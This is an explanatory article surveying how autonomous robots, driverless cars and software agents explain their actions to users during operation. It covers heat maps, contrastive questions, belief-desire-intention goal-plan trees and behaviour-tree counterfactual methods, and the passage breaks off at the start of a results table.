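# How autonomous systems explain their decisions to users during operation

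## What does it mean for a system to explain itself while it is operating?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions over time. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery robots, inspection drones and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer. People ride in these systems, supervise them, work beside them and sometimes have to take over from them. They often want to know why the system has just done something or what it will do next. A system explains itself when it gives them that information from its own record of what it sensed and decided.

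Definitions of autonomy vary in breadth. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a draft engineering standard for transparency, includes any system with the "capacity to make decisions itself, in response to some input data or stimulus", even a program that recommends loans. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) focuses on systems that make a series of related decisions in pursuit of an objective, where each decision may depend on earlier ones, on current observations and on expected future states. Robots and vehicles belong to this narrower group, and they often take one action because of another that they will take minutes later.

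### From sensing to acting

A hospital robot, for example, might carry medicine from the pharmacy to a ward. Its goal, the state it has to bring about, is that the medicine is at the ward. Before it sets off, its software computes a plan, a sequence of actions that leads to the goal: leave the pharmacy, follow the east corridor, take the lift, and stop at the nurses' desk.

While it drives, the robot repeats one loop many times a second. A laser scanner and a camera measure the surroundings, and software uses the measurements to work out the robot's position on a map and what objects are near it. A decision step selects the next action, and the motor controllers carry it out. Halfway down the corridor, the scanner detects a bed blocking its full width. The old plan no longer leads to the goal, so the software computes a new route through the west corridor, and a nurse walking behind the robot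 sees only that it turns back.

*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) divides the work of a self-driving car into perception, localisation (working out where the car is), planning and control. A fault in any of these stages can make the car stop suddenly. For example, the camera software may have mistaken a shadow for a pedestrian, or the car may have placed itself in the wrong lane. If the explanation names the wrong stage, an engineer will look for the wrong fault.

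Some robots have no plan and instead follow a policy, a rule that gives the action to take in each situation. A policy can be as short as "if something blocks the way, turn back", or it can be a trained neural network that converts camera images directly into wheel speeds. *Explainable Goal-driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2023) calls systems that model the world and plan in it deliberative, and systems that respond to events one action at a time reactive; many systems combine the two. The difference matters when a nurse asks why a robot turned back. A planning robot's memory contains the route it abandoned and the obstacle that ruled it out. A neural network may contain neither in readable form, so someone has to devise a separate method of extracting a reason from it.

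*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four earlier definitions of an explanation and then defines it as a piece of information that contributes to a person's understanding of some matter, in a given context and for a given purpose. This definition allows partial answers, since people usually reach understanding over several exchanges. It also allows one system to explain another, as when a phone app explains a coffee machine's behaviour.

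However, the explainer needs access to the decision. *Frontstage Mediation Work* (2026) describes a transport service in which software decides the routes, pick-ups and order of drop-offs, and human drivers carry them out. Passengers asked the drivers why they were taking a particular route. The drivers had little access to the system's logic, so they inferred a likely reason from experience and available cues, partly because an unconvincing answer could direct a passenger's distrust at them. Language models can also lack this access. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* that a language model without access to a robot's logs may make up its answers.

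### Who asks, and what they do with the answer

Everyone who interacts with an autonomous system has a mental model of it, a set of beliefs about how it works that they use to predict what it will do. Explanations are meant to correct or extend that model. In an example from *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai and Nagai, 2021), a person asks a household robot for a cold fizzy drink, and the robot heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. The person believes there is a cold drink in the refrigerator. The robot can correct that belief by saying, "Your younger brother drank it this morning," but not by giving a full account of its route planning. Sakai and Nagai conclude that the robot has to estimate what the user expects before it can choose a useful explanation.

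A passenger in a driverless taxi cannot steer, and mostly needs to decide whether to sit still, call for help or get out. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people who had used driverless taxis in Chinese cities and took 22 rides themselves. One rider saw "sensor lost" on the dashboard and did not know what it meant or whether it mattered. A safety driver would need an explanation more urgently, because a safety driver can take the controls.

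Operators supervise machines from outside, often several at once, and have to work out which one needs attention. They also question a robot after a mission. Sado and colleagues describe a debriefing in which an exploration robot reports the alternatives it considered, the actions it took, where events departed from the plan and how it adapted.

Co-workers share a task with the machine and need to know what to do next. *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020) describes a study in which online participants watched a robot fail to hand over a cup, without knowing that the cup was slightly out of its reach. The study tested six combinations of arm movement and head-shaking, and participants said in every one that the robot should explain itself. Shaking its head without speaking only confused them. A co-worker who knew that the robot couldn't reach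 the cup could have pushed it closer.

Test engineers and safety inspectors compare a system's behaviour with what its specification permits, so they ask about things the system has not done. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, give the example of a hypothetical wheeled rover that patrols a nuclear waste store. An inspector asks why it can't go to a certain point. The rover's software tests the instruction internally, without moving the rover, and replies that the point is closer to a storage drum than the rules allow. A regulator would plausibly ask the same question of a real rover.

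Accident investigators are the last to need an explanation and have the most time to study it. Omeiza and colleagues cite the "Molly problem", posed by the International Telecommunication Union, in which an empty self-driving vehicle hits a girl crossing the road alone and nobody sees it happen. The investigator has to reconstruct what the vehicle observed and which road rules and signs it acted on. A complete recording is much more useful for this than a user-friendly message on a screen, and ideally it includes the internal decision process, as Winfield and colleagues recommend.

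People want robots to answer many kinds of questions besides "why". Wachowiak and colleagues showed 100 people short videos and written reports of robots doing housework and collected 1,893 questions that the participants would want the robot to answer. Questions about details of what the robot had done made up 21.4%, questions about its abilities 12.6%, and why-questions 9.8%. Participants considered questions about how the robot would handle difficult situations and how it made sure its actions were correct most important, and ranked why-questions second from the bottom. Novices asked more about simple facts, such as what the robot had done. The videos lasted about 35 seconds on average and mostly showed tasks going well, so the figures may understate how much people want reasons when a robot has just done something wrong.

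### On request or volunteered, before or after

A system can explain itself when the user asks, or it can volunteer an explanation. A system that explains only on request stays quiet until somebody is interested, but it depends on the user noticing that something is odd and having a moment to ask. Volunteered explanations reach people who have noticed nothing, but interrupt them.

Surprise is one sign that a user would welcome an explanation they haven't asked for. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) gave 33 participants written scenarios in which a kitchen robot did something unexpected, such as opening the dishwasher when the dirty cups were still on the table. Each additional point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds that a participant wanted an explanation by 3.3. The participants came from universities and read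 about a robot instead of living with one, so the study doesn't show how soon people would tire of such explanations at home.

Designers can also make the timing of explanations depend on the user's instructions. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model compares the car's current manoeuvre with the passenger's latest request. It triggers an explanation only if the two clearly conflict for a safety reason, for example if the car slows down after the passenger has asked it to go faster.

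Many systems need to give some information unprompted and more on request. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes a robot that patrols a rehabilitation unit and alerts all the nursing staff on their phones when it detects a problem such as a patient on the floor. Staff who want the reasons behind the alert can open an interface.

The timing of an explanation is a separate choice. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, distinguish explanations before, during and after a task. If the delivery robot announces its detour before turning, the nurse can move the bed. An explanation during the turn tells her that the robot is not lost, and one given afterwards helps her predict what it will do at the next blocked corridor. Software agents that carry out a series of actions can explain themselves at more points. *Using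 Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) lists explanations during planning, after planning but before execution, after some or all of the actions, and at the end. An early explanation lets the user propose something else, but by the end the user can only try to reverse what the agent has done or give clearer instructions next time.

### What operation adds

Someone standing in front of a moving machine may have only a second or two to take in an explanation, whereas a bank clerk reviewing a loan decision can read it twice. Luckcuck and colleagues accept that a less detailed explanation may be the right one in an emergency, because a fuller one would use up time needed to avert the danger. Sakai and Nagai say that a human-robot team responding to a disaster may have no time for explanations at all, but they see more room for them in the home.

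Users also have limited attention. Passengers read, sleep and talk during a ride, and *When2Talk* (2026), a paper on cars that speak unprompted, notes that people receive the same form of explanation differently depending on what they are doing. For an operator at a critical moment, too much detail can delay the decision the explanation was meant to help with.

The system's own information is also incomplete, because the picture of the scene it acts on can leave out something that matters. Baier and colleagues list as an open problem how a system should account for events that its internal model did not capture, and how it should explain a change of plan partway through. One of Deng and He's interviewees was riding in a driverless taxi when it met another at a turn. Both stopped for ten or twenty minutes, by the passenger's estimate, while the screen kept repeating that there was a car ahead.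 The message was true but left out the fact that would have helped the passenger, which was that each car was apparently waiting for the other.

Above all, the user may have to step in. During one of the researchers' own rides, the taxi began to move abnormally slowly. Deng was frightened and looked for an emergency button, but found none in plain view. Deng then reached customer service through a phone icon on the screen, and a remote safety driver stopped the car. Nobody explained the incident, then or later. An explanation when the car slowed might have shown whether it needed to be stopped. Baier and colleagues point out that a system can treat explaining as one more action to choose, so its designers have to weigh the benefit of an explanation against the time and attention it takes.

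### Origins

The idea of a program explaining itself is about as old as programs that act. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023) dates to a 1971 doctoral dissertation, moved simulated blocks in response to typed commands, and according to *Visualizing Natural Language Descriptions* (2016) it could answer simple questions about the actions it had taken. Because the blocks were simulated, it never had to explain a misread sensor. Expert systems, programs that encoded specialists' knowledge as rules, made explanation a practical requirement, because a doctor was unlikely to follow advice from MYCIN, a medical program, without seeing the reasons for it. Rosenfeld and Richardson describe the first such explanations as raw traces of the program's reasoning, which assumed the reader had the designer's technical knowledge and were most useful for debugging.

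In the early 1990s, researchers in automated planning began attaching to each plan an explanation of why it was valid, and roboticists later studied the same question in physical machines. For instance, the robot navigator in *WHY* (2017) answers "Why did you do that?" by explaining in everyday language why certain decision rules favoured the move. Interest was rising quickly by then. Sado and colleagues surveyed work from 2016 to 2020 and found that interest was spreading from human-robot teamwork, navigation and healthcare into other fields. They attribute the growth to public pressure and government initiatives, including the European Union's data protection law. Baier and colleagues trace much of the modern field's identity to a research programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. They add that many early advances dealt with systems that make a single decision, such as image classifiers,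 and that research often overlooked systems that act over time.

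## How does explaining an action differ from explaining a model?

Heat maps, also called saliency maps, are a common way to explain an image classifier's output. A heat map is a copy of the input image in which colour marks the pixels that most influenced the output. Engineers also use heat maps on driving systems. Suppose a car brakes sharply on a residential street. On the heat map of the camera frame from that moment, the brightest patch lies over a ball that has just rolled out from behind a parked truck.

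*See, Attend and Brake* (2020) describes a network that bases its decision on such a map. One part estimates which areas of the road scene stand out, and another computes the probability of braking from that estimate. The paper concentrates on braking because cars almost always brake for something visible, such as a traffic light or a pedestrian, but may speed up or change lanes without any such object in view.

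### What a heat map leaves out

An engineer can learn a good deal from a heat map. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) presents heat maps for PilotNet, an Nvidia network that converts images from a front camera into steering commands. The method finds where the network's later layers respond most strongly and traces those responses back, layer by layer, to the matching pixels. On a street without lane markings, it highlighted the bottom of the parked cars, and on another road it highlighted the edge of the grass. It did not highlight a line from a pedestrian crossing, which is no guide to steering.

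The researchers then checked the maps by shifting pixels sideways in 200 images. Shifting only the highlighted regions changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting everything else had a much smaller effect. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes a monitor inside the car that shows the highlighted regions in bright green. If the bright patch in the braking example had covered a shadow instead of the ball, the engineer would have found a likely fault.

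But the map does not show what the braking was for. The ball would light up whether the network brakes for any object in its lane, has learned that children run after balls, or copies human drivers who slowed down in similar scenes. Baier and colleagues argue more generally that the features behind an action do not show how the action serves the system's long-term objective or how the system expects to handle the consequences.

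The engineer also can't safely infer what the car would have done if the scene had been different. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for a family of widely used methods that give each input feature a score, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. These methods meet two conditions. The scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on a set of comparison inputs, called the baseline, which is often a single all-black image. And if a model simply adds up a separate contribution from each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. For an additive model of this kind, the two conditions together fix the score of feature *j*:

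score of *j* = *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) − average of *f*ⱼ over the baseline

Here *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) is the contribution of feature *j* at its present value *x*ⱼ. The formula does not include the effect of a small change in *x*ⱼ. For example, a patch of road might contribute nothing to the braking output when it is black or at its present brightness, but trigger full braking if it gets slightly brighter. Its score is zero, but an engineer would be wrong to conclude that the patch is irrelevant to braking.

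Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, users of these scores cannot in general do better than random guessing at such questions. Running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, much as the PilotNet researchers did when they shifted pixels, is more reliable. Even that gives only the output for one frame. If the car does not brake now, it will be somewhere else a second later, with a different camera image and a different choice to make.

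### Decisions, algorithm and environment

Explaining a model means showing how it turns inputs into outputs, while explaining an action means saying why a system did a particular thing at a particular moment. The explanation of an action usually involves what the action was meant to achieve and what else the system could have done. Baier and colleagues list three things that may need explaining in a system that acts over time: its decisions, the algorithm that makes them, and the environment, including the system's internal model of it.

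The braking car can illustrate all three if it has a planner. An explanation of the decision might be that the car braked to leave room for a child who might follow the ball, and that it will drive on once it can see past the truck. An explanation of the algorithm would describe how, several times a second, the planner draws up candidate paths, predicts where other road users will be, rejects any path that comes too close to them and picks the fastest of the rest. An explanation of the environment would describe the scene as the car represented it, with the ball as a moving object and the space behind the truck as an area that could hide a pedestrian. If the ball was really a plastic bag, this is the explanation that would reveal the mistake.

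The scheme came out of a 2024 seminar. Baier, Keane and colleagues report in *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making* that the participating fields did not give the three equal attention. The roboticists wanted explanations of the environment to cover failures caused by a robot's own sensors and motors, while the cognitive scientists hardly discussed the environment.

An older division separates data-driven from goal-driven explanation. In *Explainable Agents and Robots*, Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019) call an explanation data-driven if it traces how input data led a black-box model to its output, and goal-driven if an agent or robot gives a lay user the reasons for its behaviour. They reviewed 62 papers on goal-driven explanation because most earlier reviews had covered the data-driven kind. The division fits a car with a learned driving policy rather badly, since the car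 is a black box trained on data and its passengers still want reasons for what it does. Sorting explanations by what they explain avoids this problem, because people can ask about the decisions of either a planner or a neural network.

### How people explain behaviour

The argument for explaining a machine's actions by its goals starts from research on how people explain one another. According to work by the psychologist Bertram Malle and others, summarised by Montese (2026) in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, people explain an action by what the person acting believed, wanted and intended. When the action looks deliberate, they most often name the intention. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of more than 250 social science publications, reports Malle and Maartje de Graaf's argument that because people ascribe human-like traits to machines, they will expect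 machines to explain themselves in the same terms.

The word "why" is also ambiguous. Miller cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguishes asking for a cause ("how come?") from asking for a purpose ("what for?"). Planets are round because of physics and for no purpose, while people design ball bearings to be round for a reason. A heat map is at best part of an answer to "how come?", but a passenger whose car has just braked is probably asking "what for?".

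According to Miller, people usually ask contrastive questions about events, such as "why did you do X instead of F?", where F, called the foil, is often what they had expected. Miller's example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "because she was hot" works if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if it is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well. Similarly, "there was a ball in the road" explains why a car braked instead of driving on, but not why it braked instead of steering round the ball.

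A foil makes explaining easier because the answer has to cover only the difference between two cases. It also shows which part of the system the user doesn't understand. But people often leave the foil unsaid. If a system assumes that "why did you brake?" means "why did you brake instead of not braking?", a proper answer would have to give every cause of the braking, as Miller notes, following the philosopher Peter Lipton.

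Some philosophers deny that every why-question has a hidden foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller also discusses, think that people sometimes just want to know how a fact came about, typically out of curiosity, and that they ask contrastive questions when something unexpected happens. The dispute makes little practical difference for autonomous systems, since users most want explanations of unexpected actions.

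### An experiment on explaining a self-driving car

Most of this research concerns how people explain other people's behaviour. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested whether people explain the behaviour of cars in the same way. They made 14 short animated driving scenes, seen from above, including one in which a car brakes as a ball rolls out from behind a truck. In a first study, 54 people in the United States each watched seven scenes and wrote about the behaviour of a blue car. The researchers called it a "self-driving car" for half of the participants and a "car" for the others.

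Each participant answered four prompts per scene:

- a descriptive prompt, which asked what the car did
- a teleological prompt, about purpose, which asked why the car took these actions over others to reach its goal
- a mechanistic prompt, which asked how the scene influenced the car
- a counterfactual prompt, which asked what changes to the scene would make the car act differently

In a second study, 382 other people rated the 986 answers to the last three prompts. Each rater saw one scene and 13 explanations, and the researchers averaged the ratings for detail, completeness and satisfaction into one quality score.

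Although nobody had asked for purposes, 138 of the 361 plain descriptions (38%) contained wording such as "in order to". Raters scored teleological and mechanistic explanations about equally, and slightly higher than counterfactual ones (coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10). The best predictor of a high rating was how much the rater thought an explanation dealt with the car's goals, desires or intentions, regardless of which prompt had produced it. This was also the best predictor of trust ratings.

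Telling writers that the car drove itself made no detectable difference. The rating questions called the car self-driving throughout, so the experiment only compared what people write about human and automated drivers. It didn't test whether readers would judge the same explanation differently for each kind of driver.

The results also don't count against contrastive questions, because the teleological prompt included a foil by asking why the car acted as it did over the alternatives. The counterfactual prompt asked people to change the causes, as in "if there had been no pedestrians, the car would have driven on". Gyevnar and colleagues point out that a counterfactual can express a purpose if it changes the action instead, as in "if the car had not stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians". They also describe earlier experiments that favoured counterfactuals, but these used much simpler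 systems. In one, a program judged whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving, and people were more satisfied with an explanation that gave the number of drinks that would have kept the person under the limit.

All the driving ratings measured how good an explanation seemed. Gyevnar and colleagues did not test whether hearing about purposes helped anyone predict what the car would do next. Because the car was an animation, the raters' preferences also can't show whether an explanation matched a real decision process.

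### Does a neural network have purposes?

People may like to hear about purposes that the machine doesn't have. PilotNet learned to reproduce the steering of human drivers, and its training data contained no goal such as "protect cyclists", so saying that it moved left to protect a cyclist may attribute to it an aim that it lacks. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, warn that people who interpret an opaque agent by what a human would do risk self-deception and harm. Gyevnar and colleagues add that a company could misuse such language after an accident, describing the car as though it were a human driver to draw attention away from its designers.

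Leaving purposes out would not remove the risk. Anjomshoae and colleagues argue that users who get no explanation make up their own, which may not match what happened inside the system.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues reply to the objection by defining purposes from behaviour, without access to the network. An observer proposes a purpose, such as stopping for pedestrians, and uses recordings to estimate how likely the system is to fulfil it from a given situation. That probability is the system's "intention". If a car approaching an occupied crossing stops 95 times out of 100, its intention to stop there is 0.95. Intention-aware policy graphs, a method of explaining learned controllers, use this definition. Further recordings could therefore refute a claim about the car's intention.

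However, Montese notes that the intention value reflects both how strongly the system's choices favour an outcome and how easy the surroundings make it. A car in a traffic jam will nearly always end up stopping, whether or not its policy favours stopping. Montese also asks whether reliable explanations are always possible for agents that contain language models, which learn to predict the next piece of text. Even an accurate intention value describes only a pattern in behaviour, so it can help a passenger predict what the car will do but doesn't identify what inside the network produced the action.

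### Faithful, plausible and justified

An explanation is faithful if it names what produced the action, and plausible if it sounds right to the user. The PilotNet heat maps were apparently both, since the highlighted regions looked sensible and turned out to control the steering. However, *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020) observes that, by everyday standards, an explanation may not need to be factual as long as the listener finds it satisfying.

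Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested a plausible explanation of a program's behaviour and found evidence against it. In the video game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and programs trained to play it are known for tunnelling through the wall and sending the ball behind it. One heat map had a bright patch at the tunnel, which suggested that the program had learned to aim at tunnels. The researchers mirrored the bricks, and in another test mirrored the ball and paddle as well. If the program had learned to aim at tunnels in general, the bright patch should have moved with the tunnel, but the pattern did not persist. They also found 46 claims about the behaviour of trained agents in 11 papers that used heat maps as evidence. Only three of the claims had additional or more direct experimental evidence.

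Conversely, a faithful explanation may be impossible for the user to understand. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues write that the most reliable explanation of a complex model would be a detailed breakdown of its code, while the easiest to understand might be a simplified description that may mislead.

Justifying an action means showing that it was a good one. Miller distinguishes this from explaining the action, because a justification need not describe how the system reached its decision. Baier and colleagues likewise caution that people may give good justifications that do not match how they made their choices.

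Suppose the car has already stopped when a child runs out after the ball. "A child was about to cross" justifies the braking. But if the log shows that the software never detected the ball and had mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, that mistake explains the braking but does not justify it. An engineer who heard only the justification would leave the fault in place.

Miller suggests that a convincing explanation could sometimes matter more than the true cause when the aim is to win a user's trust. Applying this to a safety driver would be dangerous, because the driver uses explanations to decide when to take the wheel. A convincing story about the ball would encourage the driver to rely on a car that had not detected it.

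## How can a system with explicit goals say why it acted?

Some programs store their goals explicitly and use them to choose each action, so an explanation can use the same data as the decision. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are a well-known example. A BDI agent's beliefs are its stored statements about the world, its desires are the states it has to bring about, and its intentions are the goals it has committed to pursuing. According to *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), a survey, the beliefs may be incomplete or wrong, and in most BDI systems programmers write the plans in advance. When a goal comes up, the agent finds the plans written for that goal and carries out one whose conditions hold according to its beliefs.

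Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues (2022), in *Why Bad Coffee?*, build on Malle's finding that people explain actions by citing beliefs and desires, which belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents already store. They also use a third kind of reason from Malle's research, the valuing, which their system represents as a preference for one option over another. In two surveys, participants tended to prefer explanations that included such preferences. A vague explanation ("This is the best possible coffee available") did badly in most groups.

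### The goal-plan tree

A goal-plan tree shows everything a BDI agent can do to reach a goal. The goal is at the top, smaller goals branch off below it, and actions are at the ends. For some goals the agent must do everything on the branches below, and for others it chooses one branch. Each branch it can choose may have a condition that must hold before the agent can use it. Actions have preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and postconditions, which they make true.

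Winikoff and colleagues use the example of an agent that wants coffee in an unfamiliar university building:

- Get coffee (choose one)
  - Get kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available (do all, in order)
    - Get a staff card (choose one)
      - Take its own card, if it has one
      - Borrow a colleague's card, if a colleague is available
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Use the kitchen machine
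  - Get office coffee, if Ann is in her office (do all, in order)
    - Go to Ann's office
    - Take a coffee pod
    - Use Ann's machine
  - Get shop coffee, if it has money (do all, in order)
    - Go to the shop
    - Pay
    - Collect the coffee

The kitchen coffee is free but bad, Ann's is free and decent, and the shop's is good but expensive.

### From the tree to an answer

Suppose the agent took its own card and got coffee from the kitchen. It could also have borrowed a card or bought coffee from a shop, but Ann was out. Someone asks, "Why did you take your own card?" *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes how software can collect the reasons by working upwards from the action.

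The explanation starts with the system's desires, which are the goals above the action. It leaves out goals that are achieved by choosing one of several options, because the chosen option is more informative. For example, "I wanted kitchen coffee" already implies wanting coffee.

Next come beliefs, from three places:

- the preconditions of the action and of everything the agent did before it, except those that an earlier step was bound to bring about
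- the conditions attached to the action and to the goals above it
- at each choice on the way up, the conditions that failed and so ruled out other options

The exception in the first item keeps obvious reasons out of the explanation. For example, an agent explaining why it collected coffee at the shop doesn't need to add that it was at the shop, since going there was an earlier step.

Finally, the software adds preferences. If the agent chose one option when another was available, the software records that the agent preferred the one it chose.

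The plain question produces six reasons, but only two of them remain if the user asks, "Why did you take your own card instead of borrowing a colleague's?"

| Reason | Where the software finds it | With the foil "borrowing a colleague's card" |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee | Goal above the action | Drops out, because borrowing a card serves the same goal |
| It had its own card | Precondition and condition of the action | Stays |
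| A staff card was available | Condition on the kitchen option | Drops out, because both ways of getting a card are part of the kitchen option |
| Ann was not in her office | Failed condition at the choice of coffee | Drops out, because the agent would have made the same choice of coffee either way |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Choice of card | Stays |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Choice of coffee | Drops out, because the agent would have made the same choice of coffee either way |

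The foil works as a filter. If *X* is the action and *F* the foil, the software keeps *X*'s own preconditions and condition, and otherwise takes reasons only from these parts of the tree:

goals and their conditions: ancestors(*X*) − ancestors(*F*)

choices: [ancestors(*X*) − ancestors(*F*)] + closest common ancestor of *X* and *F*

Here, ancestors(*X*) means all the goals above *X*. The closest common ancestor of the two card actions is "get a staff card", so the software leaves out everything above that goal. It also leaves out the preconditions of earlier actions, because Winikoff assumes that the user is asking about the first action they didn't expect and accepts everything before it.

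A foil doesn't always shorten the answer. If the user asks why the agent took its own card instead of going to the shop, the closest common ancestor of the two actions is "get coffee", at the top of the tree. The same rule therefore keeps all six reasons, including the agent's preference for its own card over a colleague's, which has nothing to do with the shop.

### How the length grows

To measure how much a foil shortens the answer, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees. Each had at least 20 nodes, up to five levels, and two to five branches under each goal. For each action, the software generated a run that included it, then counted the reasons in the full answer and in the answer for each valid foil.

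Full answers had up to about 25 reasons. Once they had more than ten, the median length of the contrastive answers stayed roughly constant, so the difference in length kept growing. Contrastive answers were also much shorter than full ones for two ready-made trees from a programming competition, one for controlling a lift and one for logistics.

The random trees probably exaggerate how much shorter contrastive answers are. Their actions had preconditions but no postconditions, so the software could never omit a precondition on the grounds that an earlier step had met it. Full answers therefore grew with every earlier action, while contrastive answers ignored earlier actions. In the coffee tree, by contrast, many steps exist only to make the next one possible. The count also doesn't measure which answers people like, which depended on the scenario in Winikoff's study with human participants.

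### When the user leaves the foil unsaid

If the user just asks "why?", the software finds every valid foil, computes the answer for each and combines the answers. It omits a reason only if that reason is irrelevant to every foil. A valid foil must belong to a different option of the same choice, and both the foil and the actual action must be possible first steps of their options.

Taking the card has three valid foils: borrowing a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. The answers for these foils together contain all six reasons, so in this case the user gets the full list again.

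The combined answer to "Why did you go to the kitchen?" is empty, because going to the kitchen is the second step of its option and so has no valid foil. This fits the assumption that a surprised user would have asked earlier, when the agent picked up the card. But a user who first notices the robot when it is already on its way to the kitchen would get no answer, unless the designers have the software give the full answer instead.

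### Explaining from the log

The tree shows what an agent can do, but it doesn't distinguish one occurrence from another when the agent repeats an action or a plan calls itself. If a cleaning robot picks up rubbish twice, for example, it may have had different beliefs each time. *AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes explanations from a time-stamped log of what the agent did, and labels each reason with the time at which it applied.

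A log can also show when an alternative became impossible. In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari (2026) give the example of a household robot that orders beer online. Its owner asks why it didn't get one from the fridge. Their software finds the plan behind the order and looks for plans that include fetching a beer from the fridge. If there are several, it picks the one whose conditions are most like those of the plan the robot followed. It then compares the two plans' conditions and finds that fetching a beer requires one to be in the fridge. It searches the log backwards for the event that made this condition false, and finds that the robot reached the fridge and discovered there was no beer left.

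Both methods answer one question at a time, but the mistake in the user's mental model may concern an earlier event. In *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, Dennis and Oren (2022) let the user and the agent compare their versions of events. The user can keep asking "why?" about earlier events until they reach the point where the two versions differ, although that may take many questions.

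### Robots that run behaviour trees

Behaviour trees are a popular way of controlling robots. The software sends a signal down from the top of the tree at regular intervals. Each node that receives it returns success, failure or "still running". The nodes at the bottom check a condition or carry out an action. A sequence node runs its branches from left to right and stops at the first one that does not succeed. A fallback node stops at the first branch that does not fail.

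The hospital robot that found a bed blocking the east corridor could have run this tree, where the top branch counts as the leftmost:

- Fallback
  - Sequence
    - Check that the east corridor is clear
    - Drive through the east corridor
  - Drive through the west corridor

The check fails, so the sequence fails and the fallback node moves on to the west corridor. An engineer could see this from a diagram, but a nurse probably couldn't.

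In *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025) explain a robot's actions by working out what would have made it act differently. Their software first builds a causal model, a network showing which variables affect which others. For each node in the behaviour tree, the model has variables for whether the node ran, what it returned and which action it chose. The tree supplies many of the links between variables. For example, the robot drives through the east corridor only if the check succeeds. Designers have to supply the rest, including what information each bottom node uses and changes, and how facts about the surroundings affect one another.

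When a user asks "why A and not B?", the software

1. restores the values that the log holds for that moment
2. finds all the variables that could have influenced A
3. changes one of them and recomputes everything that depends on it
4. keeps the variable as a reason if the result is now B
5. tries changing two variables at once if no single change produces B, then three, up to a set limit.

In the nurse's case, changing "east corridor clear" from false to true would send the robot east. The robot would therefore answer that it went west because the east corridor was not clear, and that it would otherwise have gone east. Love and colleagues give the example of a robot that runs memory exercises and ends one early. Asked why it didn't repeat the sequence of symbols instead, it answers that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that it would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or lower.

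To test the method, the researchers changed one starting value in a simulation and found the first point where the behaviour differed. They asked the software to explain the difference and checked whether its answers included the value they had changed. In 1,800 comparisons on random trees, the change affected behaviour 687 times, and the software found the cause every time, in under 0.4 seconds. It also found the cause in all 196 cases where behaviour changed in a simulated memory exercise, which used a tree of 33 nodes. These answers took about half a second on average and at most 1.3 seconds.

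The perfect score shows that the search works, but not that anyone could write an equally good causal model of a real patient, because the designers' model matched the rules of the simulation. The test also counted any set of explanations as a success if it included the right one. In the memory exercise, the software returned almost ten explanations per question on average, and sometimes as many as 37, so a user would need a further step to pick out the useful ones. The method also assumes that the same situation always leads to the same result, which often isn't true of real sensors and motors.

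The researchers gave the same information to two language models, which included the right cause in only 6% to 53% of their answers, depending on the model and the prompt. With the simpler prompt, the smaller model cited nonexistent variables in 188 of 190 answers. Both models are small by today's standards, so the gap may have narrowed since.

### A separate explainer for each part of a robot

A real robot rarely runs on a single tree. It may have a planner, a navigation program and a learned classifier, and its user usually doesn't know which of them caused an action. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) gives each part its own explainer and adds a selector that picks which one to use.

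They built this system for TIAGo, a wheeled robot that helps in the home, with five explainers:

- for the task planner, a language model that receives the user's instruction, the plan and the status of each step
- for navigation, a language model that reads the navigation logs
- for asking people for help, a causal model adapted from the behaviour-tree method
- for speech, a fixed message that says when an utterance has run out of time
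- for recommending pizzas, a method that ranks the ingredients by their influence on the recommendation

The selector first checks the last plan. If the plan was invalid or a step failed, it chooses the explainer for that part of the robot. Otherwise, a language model chooses an explainer based on the user's question.

The researchers set up 20 situations, mostly failures, for example by placing obstacles in the robot's way or inserting faulty plans. They ran each situation with three instructions and asked three questions about each run, for 180 questions in all. They compared HEXAR with a single language model that read all the logs, and with a version that ran all five explainers and merged their answers.

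| | HEXAR | Single language model | All explainers, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
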